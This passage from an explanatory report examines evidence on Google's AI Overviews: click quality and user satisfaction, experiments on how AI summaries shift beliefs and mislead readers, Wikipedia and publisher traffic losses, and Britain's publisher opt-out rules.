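Reid also wrote that total organic clicks from Google had been "relatively stable year-over-year" and that third-party reports of dramatic declines were inaccurate. Search Engine Roundtable noted that she gave no data and that AI Overviews had launched in the United States more than a year earlier. Both periods in her comparison therefore had AI Overviews, though the feature had spread to more countries and queries in between.

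Total clicks to websites can stay stable even if AI Overviews greatly reduce them. Suppose searches grow by 10% in a year while clicks per search fall by 9%. The total hardly changes, but if AI Overviews caused the whole fall, websites would have received 10% more clicks without them. Reid's figure and Agarwal and Sen's findings can therefore both be correct, because Reid compares one year with the next, while Agarwal and Sen compare the same weeks with and without AI Overviews.

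Google has also reported that its AI features send websites billions of clicks a week. Two billion would be less than one click a week for each of the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews in a month. Google's figure doesn't account for the clicks those people would have made on ordinary links without the AI features.

The claim about quality is easier to test. Reid defines a quality click as one where the user doesn't quickly click back. In the April 2026 interview, she said that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page and returns almost at once, and that people who want to read an article for five minutes still do. If she is right, hiding AI Overviews should bring back the bounce clicks and make the average visit look worse.

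In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen found no such difference. In both groups, users returned to the results page after about 4 in 10 clicks that opened in the same tab, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without further activity. Time spent on the website didn't differ detectably either.

A rough calculation shows what Google's account would predict. Of the 0.61 clicks per affected search without AI Overviews, about 0.38 would have happened anyway and 0.23 were extra. Suppose that 40% of the first kind led back to the results but 80% of the extra ones did. The combined rate would then be

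(0.38 × 40% + 0.23 × 80%) / 0.61 = 55%,

well above the 4 in 10 that Agarwal and Sen observed. So the missing clicks can't have been mostly quick returns. If the extra clicks led back 50% of the time, though, the combined rate would be only 44%, which would be hard to tell from 40% in a study of this size. The lost visits may have been slightly worse than the remaining ones.

Google could also be measuring something else. Sen told Seufert that the extension couldn't observe purchases, and that clicks on the citations in AI Overviews were too few to analyse separately. Visits from those citations might be unusually valuable to a shop, but they would have to make up for the lost ordinary visits, in which users seemed just as engaged as in the visits that remained.

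A bounce isn't always a bad visit for the user. Someone who opens a page to find the date of the next full moon, reads it and leaves has got what they came for. If an AI Overview gives the correct date, that person saves a few seconds and the website loses a visit, but a measure of click quality doesn't count the time saved.

### Satisfaction and benefit

Reid's third argument is that people are "happier with the experience". At the end of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how satisfied they were with Google Search, how good its information was and how easy it was to find. More than 90% answered. Average ratings on the five-point scales were about 4 with and without AI Overviews, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

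How much this rules out depends on the size of the groups. With *n* people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

2.8 × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations, using the usual 5% threshold. With about 356 people per group, that comes to 0.21. If ratings typically vary by about one point from person to person, this is what would happen if one person in five gave a rating one point higher. The survey would probably have detected an improvement of that size, but could easily have missed one half as large.

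A useful feature might well produce a smaller improvement than that. AI Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches and turned about 18% of those into zero-click searches, so they stopped people from visiting a website in roughly 8 of every 100 searches. Even if each of those 8 went much better because of the AI Overview, people might not change their rating of a search engine they had used for years. Agarwal made a similar point to Seufert, that people may not remember a slight gain in convenience two weeks later. The survey can detect large changes, as the low ratings for AI Mode show.

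Satisfaction is also only one possible benefit of a search feature. The survey didn't measure time saved, and people are poor judges of small amounts of it. In the April draft, people without AI Overviews made about 7.6 more organic clicks on affected searches over the two weeks. If each visit took a minute (an invented figure), the extra visits would take each person less than eight minutes, which few would notice, but would add up to more than 12 million hours for 100 million people. Some of that time would be wasted on slow pages, and some would be spent on reading that people enjoyed or learned from. The registered plan includes time on the results page and on the websites people visit, so the extension's data could show how long whole searches took with and without AI Overviews.

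The survey also didn't measure whether people found correct answers, learned anything or made better decisions. Someone who reads that ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril, and never sees the warning about kidneys, may be more satisfied with how easy the search was than someone who opens three health websites and finds conflicting advice, but less well informed. A satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 could therefore miss both harms and benefits.

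The survey therefore does not fully support Agarwal's summary of the revised paper, that AI Overviews divert traffic "without improving the user experience". In one place, the April draft more carefully limits the finding to the aspects of user experience that the survey covered. Google's claim that users are happier has even less public support, because Reid gave no figures for it.

The experiment also didn't measure whether people prefer to have AI Overviews. Nobody in the two main groups chose a version, and most didn't notice which one they had, so the results don't test Reid's claim in an interview that "people want AI on the web together". Researchers could show people both versions and then let them pick one for the next month, or ask how much money they would accept to give up AI Overviews. Either method would measure preference more directly than a satisfaction survey, although people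 might still prefer an answer that misinforms them.

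## Experiments on what readers believe and decide

Some researchers have tested what people believe after a search, which satisfaction ratings like those in Agarwal and Sen's survey don't show. They randomly assigned people to different search pages or tools, then asked for their opinion or gave them a question with a known answer. Most built imitation pages or their own tools, using models that are now out of date, and none tested the page Google introduced in May 2026.

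### Opinions about raw milk and fluoride

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues tested whether a summary can change opinions. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 American adults an imitation results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. They had registered their main predictions in advance. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

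About 400 people saw only these results. The other 1,600 also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summary from the headlines and extracts on the page, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore repeated some of the facts already on the page and added none.

Participants then used six-point scales to rate how good, beneficial and wise the practice was. They also said how likely they were to do it themselves (drink raw milk, for example) and whether they supported restrictions. The table gives the average shift toward the summary's stance, compared with people who saw no summary. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

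| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| View of restrictions | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

A shift of 0.25 is a little under 0.4 points on the six-point scale. It would move a person from the middle of the group to a more favourable view than about 60% of the others held. The change is modest, but it happened over one paragraph and a few minutes.

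Only the summaries of harms clearly changed intentions and views on policy, but when Xu, Dash and colleagues compared them directly with the summaries of benefits, the differences weren't statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't show that warnings persuade better than recommendations. They had planned it to detect effects of 0.20 or more, so it may have missed smaller effects from the summaries of benefits.

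Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations for summaries of harms and 0.10 for summaries of benefits, and only the difference for harms was significant on its own. Position made no clear difference to intentions or policy views. By these figures, a summary of harms in the middle of the page still had roughly half the effect on attitudes of one at the top, so moving AI Overviews down the page might reduce their influence on opinion without removing it.

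Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who said they knew little about the subject and on people who trusted AI in general. Summaries of harms also had more effect on the intentions and policy views of people who trusted AI, but familiarity with the subject made little consistent difference to these effects. However, participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so some may have rated AI as more trustworthy because they found the summary convincing.

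### What an imitation page leaves out

The researchers instructed GPT-4o to write one-sided summaries. Real AI Overviews on debate topics often present both sides, although about a third of those that Grossman and colleagues collected opened with a plain yes or no. The figure of 0.25 therefore estimates how much a one-sided summary can move opinion, and the average AI Overview probably moves it less. A balanced one might even reduce the influence of the first link.

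The experiment also had no group that read a summary by a human editor, or an extract from one website in the same box. Any prominent paragraph might have had the same effect, so the result doesn't show that people defer to AI in particular.

Participants couldn't open the results, and the web addresses were invented, so nobody could prefer a health agency's page to a shop's. Without those cues, the summary may have influenced them more than it would on Google. Participants also didn't choose the subject, whereas people who look up raw milk at home usually have a reason, and often an opinion that shows in the wording of the query.

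Half the participants finished the whole study, survey included, in under five minutes. A change measured that soon could disappear by the next day, last, or grow as people see similar summaries again, and a single immediate survey can't show which. What people say they intend to drink is also weak evidence of what they later drink.

Attitudes on more heated subjects may be harder to shift. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, gave 483 people a results page with an AI overview and an AI-generated podcast on the same subject. Attitudes changed more on moderately controversial questions, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on abortion, gun control and immigration. Every page had an overview, so the experiment can't isolate the overview's effect, but the difference between topics is a reason not to apply the raw milk result to party politics.

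### When the answer is wrong

When a question has a known answer, researchers can judge whether a change of opinion is for the better. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked each of 261 people one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help women with fertility problems (no), whether melatonin helps with jet lag (yes), and whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps low back pain (no). The answers in parentheses come from the Cochrane network's reviews of medical trials.

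Participants could type any query and open any result. One group saw only ordinary links. A second group also saw an overview written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had instructed to answer the medical question incorrectly. A third group saw the same kind of false overview, plus a chatbot that coached them in checking sources but declined to give the answer.

| Group | People | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 7) | Opened at least one result |
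|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 88 | 65.9% | 5.33 | 85.2% |
| Links and false overview | 81 | 43.2% | 5.27 | 64.2% |
| Links, false overview and coach | 92 | 52.2% | 5.08 | 42.4% |

Because Bink and colleagues were testing four hypotheses, they counted a difference as significant only if its *p*-value was below 0.0125, instead of the usual 0.05. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one by chance alone. The false overview's effect was significant (*p* < 0.001), but the groups were so small that the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 37 percentage points.

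The coached group scored 14 points lower than the links-only group, but the difference did not reach the study's threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.043). Bink and colleagues treat the two groups as performing on a par, which is too generous to the coach. The coached group may well have done worse, and the study was too small to tell. It was also too small to show that coaching helped, since the coached group's 9-point advantage over the uncoached group could easily be chance. Participants spent about three minutes on average talking to the coach, many then opened no results, and several complained that it wouldn't simply answer.

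If people who ignored the false overview did as well as the links-only group, about a third of readers adopted its answer (1 − 43.2/65.9 = 34%), even though they were free to use the ten links below it. The groups' confidence hardly differed, so readers seem to have had little sense that anything was wrong.

Ordinary search misled people too. Extracts that contained only a "yes" were about twice as common as those with only a "no", and they received 56.0% of first clicks, compared with 1.8% for the "no" extracts. Across all three groups, 89.4% of people were right about melatonin, where the answer is yes, but only 32.6% were right about traction, which is worse than chance. A correct overview might have helped a great deal with traction, but no group saw one, so the experiment measures only the harm from wrong answers.

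In the spring of 2023, Spatharioti, then a researcher at Microsoft, and three colleagues there asked 90 people which car in each of five pairs had more cargo space relative to its length (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Some people used a conventional search tool built on Bing. The others used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that answered from its training and gave no links.

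On the first four pairs, people using the model chose correctly 95.3% of the time and people using search 92.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Model users took 1.6 minutes per pair, compared with 3.4 for search users. Model users also rated the experience higher, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.10.

The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the space with them folded down. Accuracy among the model's users fell to 47%, compared with 93% among search users. Everyone who used the model chose according to the answer they received, whether it was right or wrong. Nobody asked again after seeing a strangely small figure for a large car. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

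GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and a current system that retrieves web pages would probably be right about the Toyota, so GPT-3.5's error rate is not a guide to Google's in 2026. How people respond to a wrong answer may have changed less, as a newer experiment suggests. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used GPT-4.1 with web search. They had hoped to reuse questions that earlier models had failed, but current models could answer most of them, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves. One question was which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people (a tigress in Champawat).

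In one experiment, 199 participants saw a chatbot's answer to every question, and the researchers made half of the answers each person saw wrong. Participants could check an answer by clicking a button that opened Google's plain web results or by using any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Many still accepted wrong answers. Some people checked every time and others never did, and their existing trust in chatbots was a better predictor of whether they checked than any feature of the answer. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used emojis and a friendly tone.

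People who consulted a second AI source tended to be more accurate, while those who consulted ordinary websites did not. This is weak evidence that AI is the better check, because participants chose their own sources and the researchers had picked questions on which web pages conflict.

Yazan and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and others, in which people answering medical questions could search the web as well as read a chatbot's reply. Searching made them less likely to agree blindly with the chatbot, but they still scored lower than people who had no AI.

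The results look better in experiments without planted errors. *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, by the German market research institute NIM, describes an experiment in which 1,503 Americans used ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks. Yazan and colleagues summarise what appears to be the same study, and report that the chatbot's users visited fewer websites but made choices that were no worse.

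### Signals of reliability

If readers can't easily spot an error, they may judge an answer by its appearance. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which 4,927 American adults saw text from real AI Overviews on nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some people saw the text presented as an AI answer, and others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the AI version slightly less, although this difference was not statistically significant in one of the researchers' own checks. They were also less willing to share the AI version with a friend, and that difference remained significant.

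Adding links to an AI answer increased people's trust in it and their willingness to share it. Broken or invented links had the same effect as accurate ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. Google's explanation of how AI Overviews work made no difference on average.

The text was the same in each case, so these participants were treating the presence of a link as evidence for claims that were not necessarily false. Links led people to click more and spend longer on the answer, but too few seem to have noticed the bad links to lower average trust. Pew found that people on Google clicked a source in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits, so even fewer would notice bad links there. An unsupported claim with a link beside it probably gains as much trust as a supported one. The effect was clear for questions about inflation,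 police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six, including the one on vaccines.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also found that people trusted a commercial chatbot's answers more when they had citations, even when the researchers had attached the citations at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the irrelevant citations, or these people may have been doubtful to begin with.

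A more informative signal would show which parts of an answer are likely to be wrong. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a measurement red when GPT-3 had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult pair of cars, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red highlighting alone, and 58% when the other measurements were also coloured green. Most people who saw the colours asked at least one more question before deciding.

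Aral and colleagues recommend this kind of highlighting to search companies, arguing that it reduces overreliance without slowing users down. It did slow them somewhat, because the additional questions took time. Li and Aral found that highlighting also had the drawback of lowering trust in AI answers, even when it marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones.

The two findings are compatible because lower trust helps when the answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. The value of a warning therefore depends on how closely it tracks real errors. Spatharioti and colleagues designed their test so that the wrong figures would be the ones to which the model assigned low probability. But a search engine that repeats a scammer's phone number from several websites might assign that number a high probability and colour it green.

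### Learning and the range of views

People can get a correct answer and still learn less than they would have from a web search. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 people, as summarised in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web* (2025). They theorise that people who find and combine sources themselves understand a subject more deeply than people who read a finished synthesis, even when the core facts are the same.

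infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes research in which participants learned about a topic with a language model or web search and then wrote advice about it. 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from rated the advice based on a model as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. These outside ratings are the most useful result because people are poor judges of how deeply they understand something.

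The people writing the advice had little reason to make an effort, since their pay did not depend on its quality, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. Someone reading about their own illness may keep reading after the first summary, which would shrink the difference between AI summaries and web search. Depth hardly matters when someone only needs a quick fact, such as a phone number.

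A study by Yang and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, partly conflicts with this result. Among people learning about complex subjects, those who could use a chat tool alongside ordinary search learned more in the short term but did not remember more later. Tests of facts straight after reading and ratings of written advice measure different things, so both results could be right.

Conversational search may also narrow what people look for. In a 2024 experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, as Aral and colleagues summarise it, people asked for and read a narrower range of views when they used a language model than when they used conventional search. When the model's answers included opinions, they tended to reinforce what people already thought. One plausible reason for the narrowing is that a full sentence gives people more room to build their own view into the question. For example, "why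 is fluoride in water dangerous" assumes that it is dangerous.

This matters more for AI Mode than for a single AI Overview, because each follow-up question gives the user another chance to steer the answer. In the experiment on raw milk and fluoride, by contrast, participants could not influence the summary's stance, and reading it shifted their views toward that stance. Generated answers may persuade people who have no firm view and make committed people more entrenched in theirs, but neither experiment tested both effects together.

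### Whether a fallible answer helps overall

A generated answer that is sometimes wrong can still leave people better informed, depending on what they would have believed without it. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the answer is right, *f* the share of readers who adopt it, and *b* the share who would have been right without it. Suppose that readers adopt right and wrong answers equally often, and that those who ignore the answer do as well as people who never saw one. The share of readers who end up right is then

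*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*,

and the change that the answer causes is *f* × (*a* − *b*). The answer improves accuracy when it is right more often than its readers would have been.

In the invented example below, the answer is right 90% of the time and 70% of readers adopt it. The rows differ only in the question. The middle rows also assume that the answer is no more likely to be wrong for readers who would have been wrong without it.

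| | Obscure question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the answer | 60% | 97% |
| Corrected by the answer | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.40 = 25.2% | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.03 = 1.9% |
| Misled by the answer | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.60 = 4.2% | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 6.8% |
| Right with the answer | 81.0% | 92.1% |

The same answer raises accuracy by 21 percentage points on the obscure question and lowers it by about 5 on the easy one. An audit that reported only the 90% figure would not show this difference.

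If readers could tell right answers from wrong ones, much of the harm would disappear. If they adopted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the answer to the easy question would correct 2.4% of readers and mislead 2.9%, leaving 96.5% of them right. Reliable highlighting would help readers tell the difference, but a link that raises trust in every answer would not.

In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, the links-only group was right 65.9% of the time, and about 34% of readers adopted the false overview. If readers would adopt a true overview equally often, overviews that were right 90% of the time would have raised accuracy on the same three questions to about 74%. The experiment is strong evidence that a wrong overview does damage, but it is compatible with a net benefit from overviews that are usually right.

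In the car experiment, by contrast, people using GPT-3.5 were right less often than people using search, about 86% of the time against 92%, averaged over all five pairs. But that average depends on the researchers' choice to make one pair in five difficult. GPT-3.5 users were 3 points more accurate than search users on an ordinary pair and 46 points less accurate on the difficult one, which involved a Toyota. The two groups would have been equally accurate overall if about one pair in 16 had been like the Toyota pair. Even that estimate may be too favorable to the model, since its 3-point advantage could be due to chance.

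Net accuracy weights every mistake equally and leaves out time saved. On the obscure question, the answer corrects six people for each one it misleads, which is a good ratio for trivia. But if someone asks about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, a false warning might lead to an unnecessary call to the pharmacist, while a false reassurance could damage their kidneys. If misleading one person does more than six times as much harm as correcting one person does good, the answer is harmful on balance, even though it leaves more people with the right belief.

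To apply the formula to AI Overviews, researchers would need all three values for the same real searches. Oumi's test suggests that *a* was about 91% for difficult trivia in early 2026, and it is probably different for health. In the experiments, *f* ranged from about a third of readers when links were on the same page to nearly everyone when the model was the only tool. Researchers know least about *b*, because most audits check the generated answer and don't test whether people can find the answer without it.

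Better models will raise *a*, but people may stop checking a source that is almost always right. If the answer is right 99% of the time and 95% of readers adopt it, accuracy on the easy question rises from 97% to 98.9%. Errors are then rare, but 95% of the readers who see one believe it.

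## Traffic to Wikipedia and publishers, and the regulators' response

If generated answers reduce visits, some websites may lose the income or volunteers that keep their pages accurate, which would eventually leave poorer sources for everyone. Most research covers only whether visits fall.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Generated answers reduce visits | Strong for clicks from Google in general, weaker for particular websites |
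| Fewer visits reduce income or contributions | Likely for sites that sell advertising, but the figures come mostly from publishers |
| Websites publish less, or worse | One travel blog's closure, and an older study of Chinese Wikipedia |
| Search results and generated answers get worse | None |
| Users know less or make worse decisions | None |

### English Wikipedia and its counterparts

Wikipedia is unusually easy to study because it publishes its own traffic figures and covers the same subjects in many languages. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared traffic to English articles with traffic to articles on the same subjects in other languages around the American launch of AI Overviews in 2024.

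Google began testing AI Overviews on some American searches on March 22, 2024, almost two months before the full launch there, and extended them to Brazil, India, Indonesia and Japan on August 15. If AI Overviews keep people from opening Wikipedia, English articles should have lost readers between those dates relative to the same articles in Portuguese, Hindi, Indonesian and Japanese.

A draft from February 2026 put the loss at about 15%, a figure that Xu and colleagues repeat. An October revision of the draft, with changes to the data and method, lowered the estimate to about 5%. The February figures show how one choice in the calculation can produce a gap of that size. They cover 52,262 English articles and 109,120 counterparts for 146 days before and 146 days after the test began. The second row below combines the draft's separate averages for the four languages.

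| Average article | Views a day before | Views a day after | Change in views | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| Counterpart | 153.4 | 132.7 | About −21 | −13.5% |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, as in the earlier example of clicks in the United States and Germany. This method is called difference-in-differences. It gives 242 − 21 = 221 views a day, or 15% of 1,458.

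This assumes that English articles would otherwise have lost the same number of views as their counterparts, although the English articles started with almost ten times as many. If English views had instead fallen by the same percentage, 13.5%, they would have ended at about 1,261 a day. The actual figure of 1,216 is only 3.5% lower. A proportional version of the model, run as a check, also gave 3.5%.

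The proportional assumption is much more believable here. If general interest in Wikipedia falls enough to take 21 views from a page that had 153, it will probably take far more than 21 from a page that had 1,458. The draft defends absolute numbers because advertising income depends on the number of views. That is a good reason to report the loss in views, but it doesn't help predict how English traffic would have changed. The draft also suggests that the proportional model gives too little weight to very popular pages, but the calculation above counts every view equally and still gives 3.5%.

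The October revision uses the proportional method. It counts only visits that came from search engines, which are the visits AI Overviews could prevent, and it compares English with German and French. Neither Germany nor France had AI Overviews yet in 2024. With *E* for English search visits, *C* for visits to the counterparts, and 0 and 1 for the months before and after the launch, the estimated effect is

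(*E*₁ / *E*₀) / (*C*₁ / *C*₀) − 1.

From May to December 2024, search visits to English articles were 5.5% lower than expected from the German comparison and 4.8% lower than expected from the French one. Each estimate covers about half a million articles. Allowing for chance, the true figures could be between about 2% and 8%.

### What could still bias the estimate

The revised estimates assume parallel trends in percentage terms, meaning that without the launch, English traffic would have changed by the same percentage as German and French traffic. In the five months before the launch, English traffic showed no statistically significant trend relative to German or French. Repeating the analysis with a false launch date of March 2024 also showed no significant fall.

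The monthly figures show that English had been gaining slightly on French before May. If that trend had continued, the loss against French would be about 11% instead of 5%. A stricter test measures how much the trends could have drifted apart for other reasons before the result became inconclusive. The fall is still statistically significant if the monthly drift after the launch was up to 40% as large as the biggest monthly drift before it (35% for French). Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan consider this reassuring, because a small drift in one direction adds up over eight months. But five months is a short record, and a drift as large as the biggest earlier one, repeated every month, could account for the whole result.

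Several events could have caused such a drift. On May 13, 2024, the same week AI Overviews launched in the United States, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster model that was also available to non-paying users. People in Germany and France could use it too, but if English speakers adopted it faster, some of the visits were lost to ChatGPT rather than to AI Overviews. The American election in November probably had the opposite effect, by sending more readers to English articles.

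The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison language. The revision includes a separate comparison with Japanese that ends in July 2024. The average English article's monthly search visits fell from 5,836 to 4,947, while the average Japanese counterpart's rose from 926 to 941. The formula above gives a fall of 16.5%, three times the German estimate. Much of that may be due to the school calendar, since American students are on holiday for much of May to July and Japanese students mostly aren't. The German and French comparisons are preferable in this respect because those countries' school holidays are closer to American ones.

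A loss of about 5% also understates the effect on readers who had AI Overviews, because many of English Wikipedia's readers live in countries where Google had not yet launched them. If, hypothetically, half of English Wikipedia's visits from search came from places with AI Overviews, a 5% fall overall would mean a 10% fall in those places. Google also showed AI Overviews for fewer searches in 2024 than in 2026. A small loss for Wikipedia in 2024 is therefore compatible with the larger loss of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's randomized experiment.

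The February draft found the largest falls for articles on culture (19.6%) and the smallest for science and technology (7.4%). These percentages are weak evidence of a difference between topics because they come from the version of the study that compared absolute numbers of views. A difference is plausible, though, since a short answer may satisfy someone who wants an actor's age but not someone trying to understand a proof.

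### What publishers report

Most publishers keep their traffic figures private, so the public evidence about them is worse than the evidence about Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next, an American publishers' association, in which the median member's visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10% lower than a year earlier. Twice as many members reported declines as gains. The music publication Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for losing 70% of its advertising revenue, and a travel blog, The Planet D, closed after its traffic fell by 90%.

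These figures don't show what traffic would have been without AI Overviews. Both years in the survey came after the American launch, and between them Google changed its rankings, some readers moved to chatbots and the news changed. The association represents companies with a financial interest in the dispute. The two individual sites are known because their losses were extreme, and a 90% fall is far larger than the randomized experiment suggests AI Overviews alone would cause.

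Researchers without access to publishers' own records often buy estimates from companies such as Similarweb and Semrush. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) tests whether such estimates reflect known events. Google had an outage on May 1, 2024, and Bing had one lasting several hours on May 23. Similarweb's daily figures for search visits to 7,791 popular websites show no clear drop on either day. A short outage might remove only a small share of a day's visits, but Bing's should probably have caused a visible drop.

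The likely reason is that these companies don't count visits. They collect partial data, for instance from a panel of users, and use a model to estimate the rest. If the model smooths out sudden changes, the reported effect is roughly

(1 − λ) × true effect + λ × effect already present in the smoothed series,

where λ is the weight the model puts on a site's past. Suppose that visits really fall by 20%, that λ is 0.6, and that the smoothed series hasn't begun to fall. The reported drop is then only 8%. For a lasting change such as AI Overviews, the smoothed series catches up after some months, so an immediate loss can look like a gradual one.

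Two other problems don't fade in the same way. A company may use Google traffic to help estimate visits from smaller search engines, so a fall in visits from Google can appear as a fall in visits from those engines too. AI Overviews could also change how well the panel represents everyone else. For example, if the panel consisted mostly of desktop users and sites lost more visits from phone users, the company's figures would understate the loss. The errors can therefore make an effect look smaller, larger or reversed, and an outsider usually can't tell which. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan recommend using the data for description, not for estimating what caused a change.

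### From lost visits to poorer sources

Many of the websites that AI Overviews rely on earn money from visits. Xu and colleagues found visible advertisements on 50.6% of the 61,212 links in their sample. The true share must be higher, because they counted every social media page as ad-free. The measured share varies by subject, from 63% for hobbies and 60% for sport to 28% for health and 29% for law and government.

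The low rate for health suggests that a fall in advertising income would do less damage to the sources of medical answers than to sports coverage. Hospitals and public agencies have other funding, but some health sites depend on subscriptions or sales, which also require visits. An advertisement on a cited page shows that losing visits could cost the publisher money, but it doesn't show whether any visits were lost.

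Google's search advertisements appeared on 2.2% of the pages with an AI Overview, and above the AI Overview on 0.5%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that Google keeps its advertising income while publishers lose theirs. But they sampled trending searches, very few of which come from people who want to buy something, so the result provides little evidence about Google's income from AI Overviews.

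The February draft of the Wikipedia study estimated that Wikipedia had 11.5 million fewer views a day, and that this would cost a commercial publisher of the same size $36 million to $102 million a year at typical advertising prices. The 3.5% estimate from the same data implies a loss of about 2.3 million views a day, or roughly $7 million to $20 million a year. Wikipedia has no advertisements and relies on donations and volunteers, so fewer readers could mean fewer of both.

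Volunteers may contribute less to Wikipedia when fewer people can read their work. Zhang and Zhu tested this in a 2011 study, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, using the blocking of Chinese Wikipedia in mainland China. Contributors outside the mainland, who could still edit, contributed less after the block. But the block removed a huge part of the audience at once, along with many fellow editors, so a loss of 5% of search visits might have a much smaller effect, or no detectable effect.

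Earlier disputes over news aggregators give reason to doubt that summaries always hurt publishers. Other publishers got less traffic when Google News dropped Associated Press articles, and Spanish publishers lost visits when Google News closed in Spain in 2014. But aggregators sent readers to articles by showing them headlines, while an AI Overview can answer the question directly.

Xu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which publishers produce less, Google relies more on social media, and its answers become less faithful to their sources. Their own results don't support the last step, because they found that the credibility of the sources was largely unrelated to how faithfully the answers represented them. The greater danger is that the answers would accurately repeat false claims from unreliable sources.

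Some losses might even help users, since sites that exist to collect advertising money from copied articles also depend on search visits. Whether the web gets worse depends on which sites shrink. To find out, researchers would have to follow a fixed set of sites for several years, record how often their pages are updated and how accurate they are, and compare sites that lost many search visits with similar sites that lost few.

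### Britain's opt-out

Britain was the first country to require Google to let websites keep their content out of AI features in search. In October 2025, the CMA decided that Google has "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), published on June 3, requires Google to let websites opt out without lowering their ranking or displaying them differently in the ordinary results. Most of the requirement came into force on December 3, 2026, but Google has until early March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page.

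The opt-out covers both training and grounding, which is the use of a retrieved page as a source for an answer. Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned from a page, and it may still use a publisher's text that it finds in an open-source dataset. The rules apply to answers shown to users in Britain, wherever the publisher is based.

Google had announced in March that it was working on such a control. The Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS reports in *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) that by early June Google was testing one with a limited number of British websites and planned to release it gradually worldwide. The control covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover, Google's personalised feed of articles. Google also planned a dashboard showing publishers which of their pages appear in AI results. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026)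 also reported that the controls would be available globally.

Many publishers had wanted Google to use separate crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, for ordinary search and for AI, so that they could block one and allow the other. The CMA thought this would work about as well as the opt-out but cost more. Several publishers also wanted to choose between AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA rejected this as too complicated for the benefit. It set no payment terms, but said it would bring forward further measures if publishers couldn't get fair value for their content.

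The requirement should improve the evidence on traffic. Google has to tell each publisher how often its content appears in AI features, how many clicks it gets there and what share of appearances leads to a click. It must also label visits that come from AI features, so that publishers can check for themselves whether these visitors stay longer or buy more. These figures don't cover people who read the answer without clicking, so publishers still won't know how many visits they lost.

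### Whether opting out brings readers back

Critics of the opt-out argue that it can't restore visits if Google still shows an answer written from other sources. The example below uses invented numbers for one website over 1,000 searches. It assumes that the site loses 40% of its visits when an AI Overview appears, which is close to the estimate from the randomized experiment.

| Situation | Clicks on the ordinary link | Clicks on the link in the AI Overview | Total |
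|---|---|---|---|
| No AI Overview | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The AI Overview cites the site | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| The site opts out and the AI Overview still appears | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| The site opts out and the AI Overview disappears | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the answer still appears, opting out costs the site two more clicks. If *p* is the chance that the answer disappears because the site has left, opting out brings more visits when

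100*p* + 58(1 − *p*) > 60,

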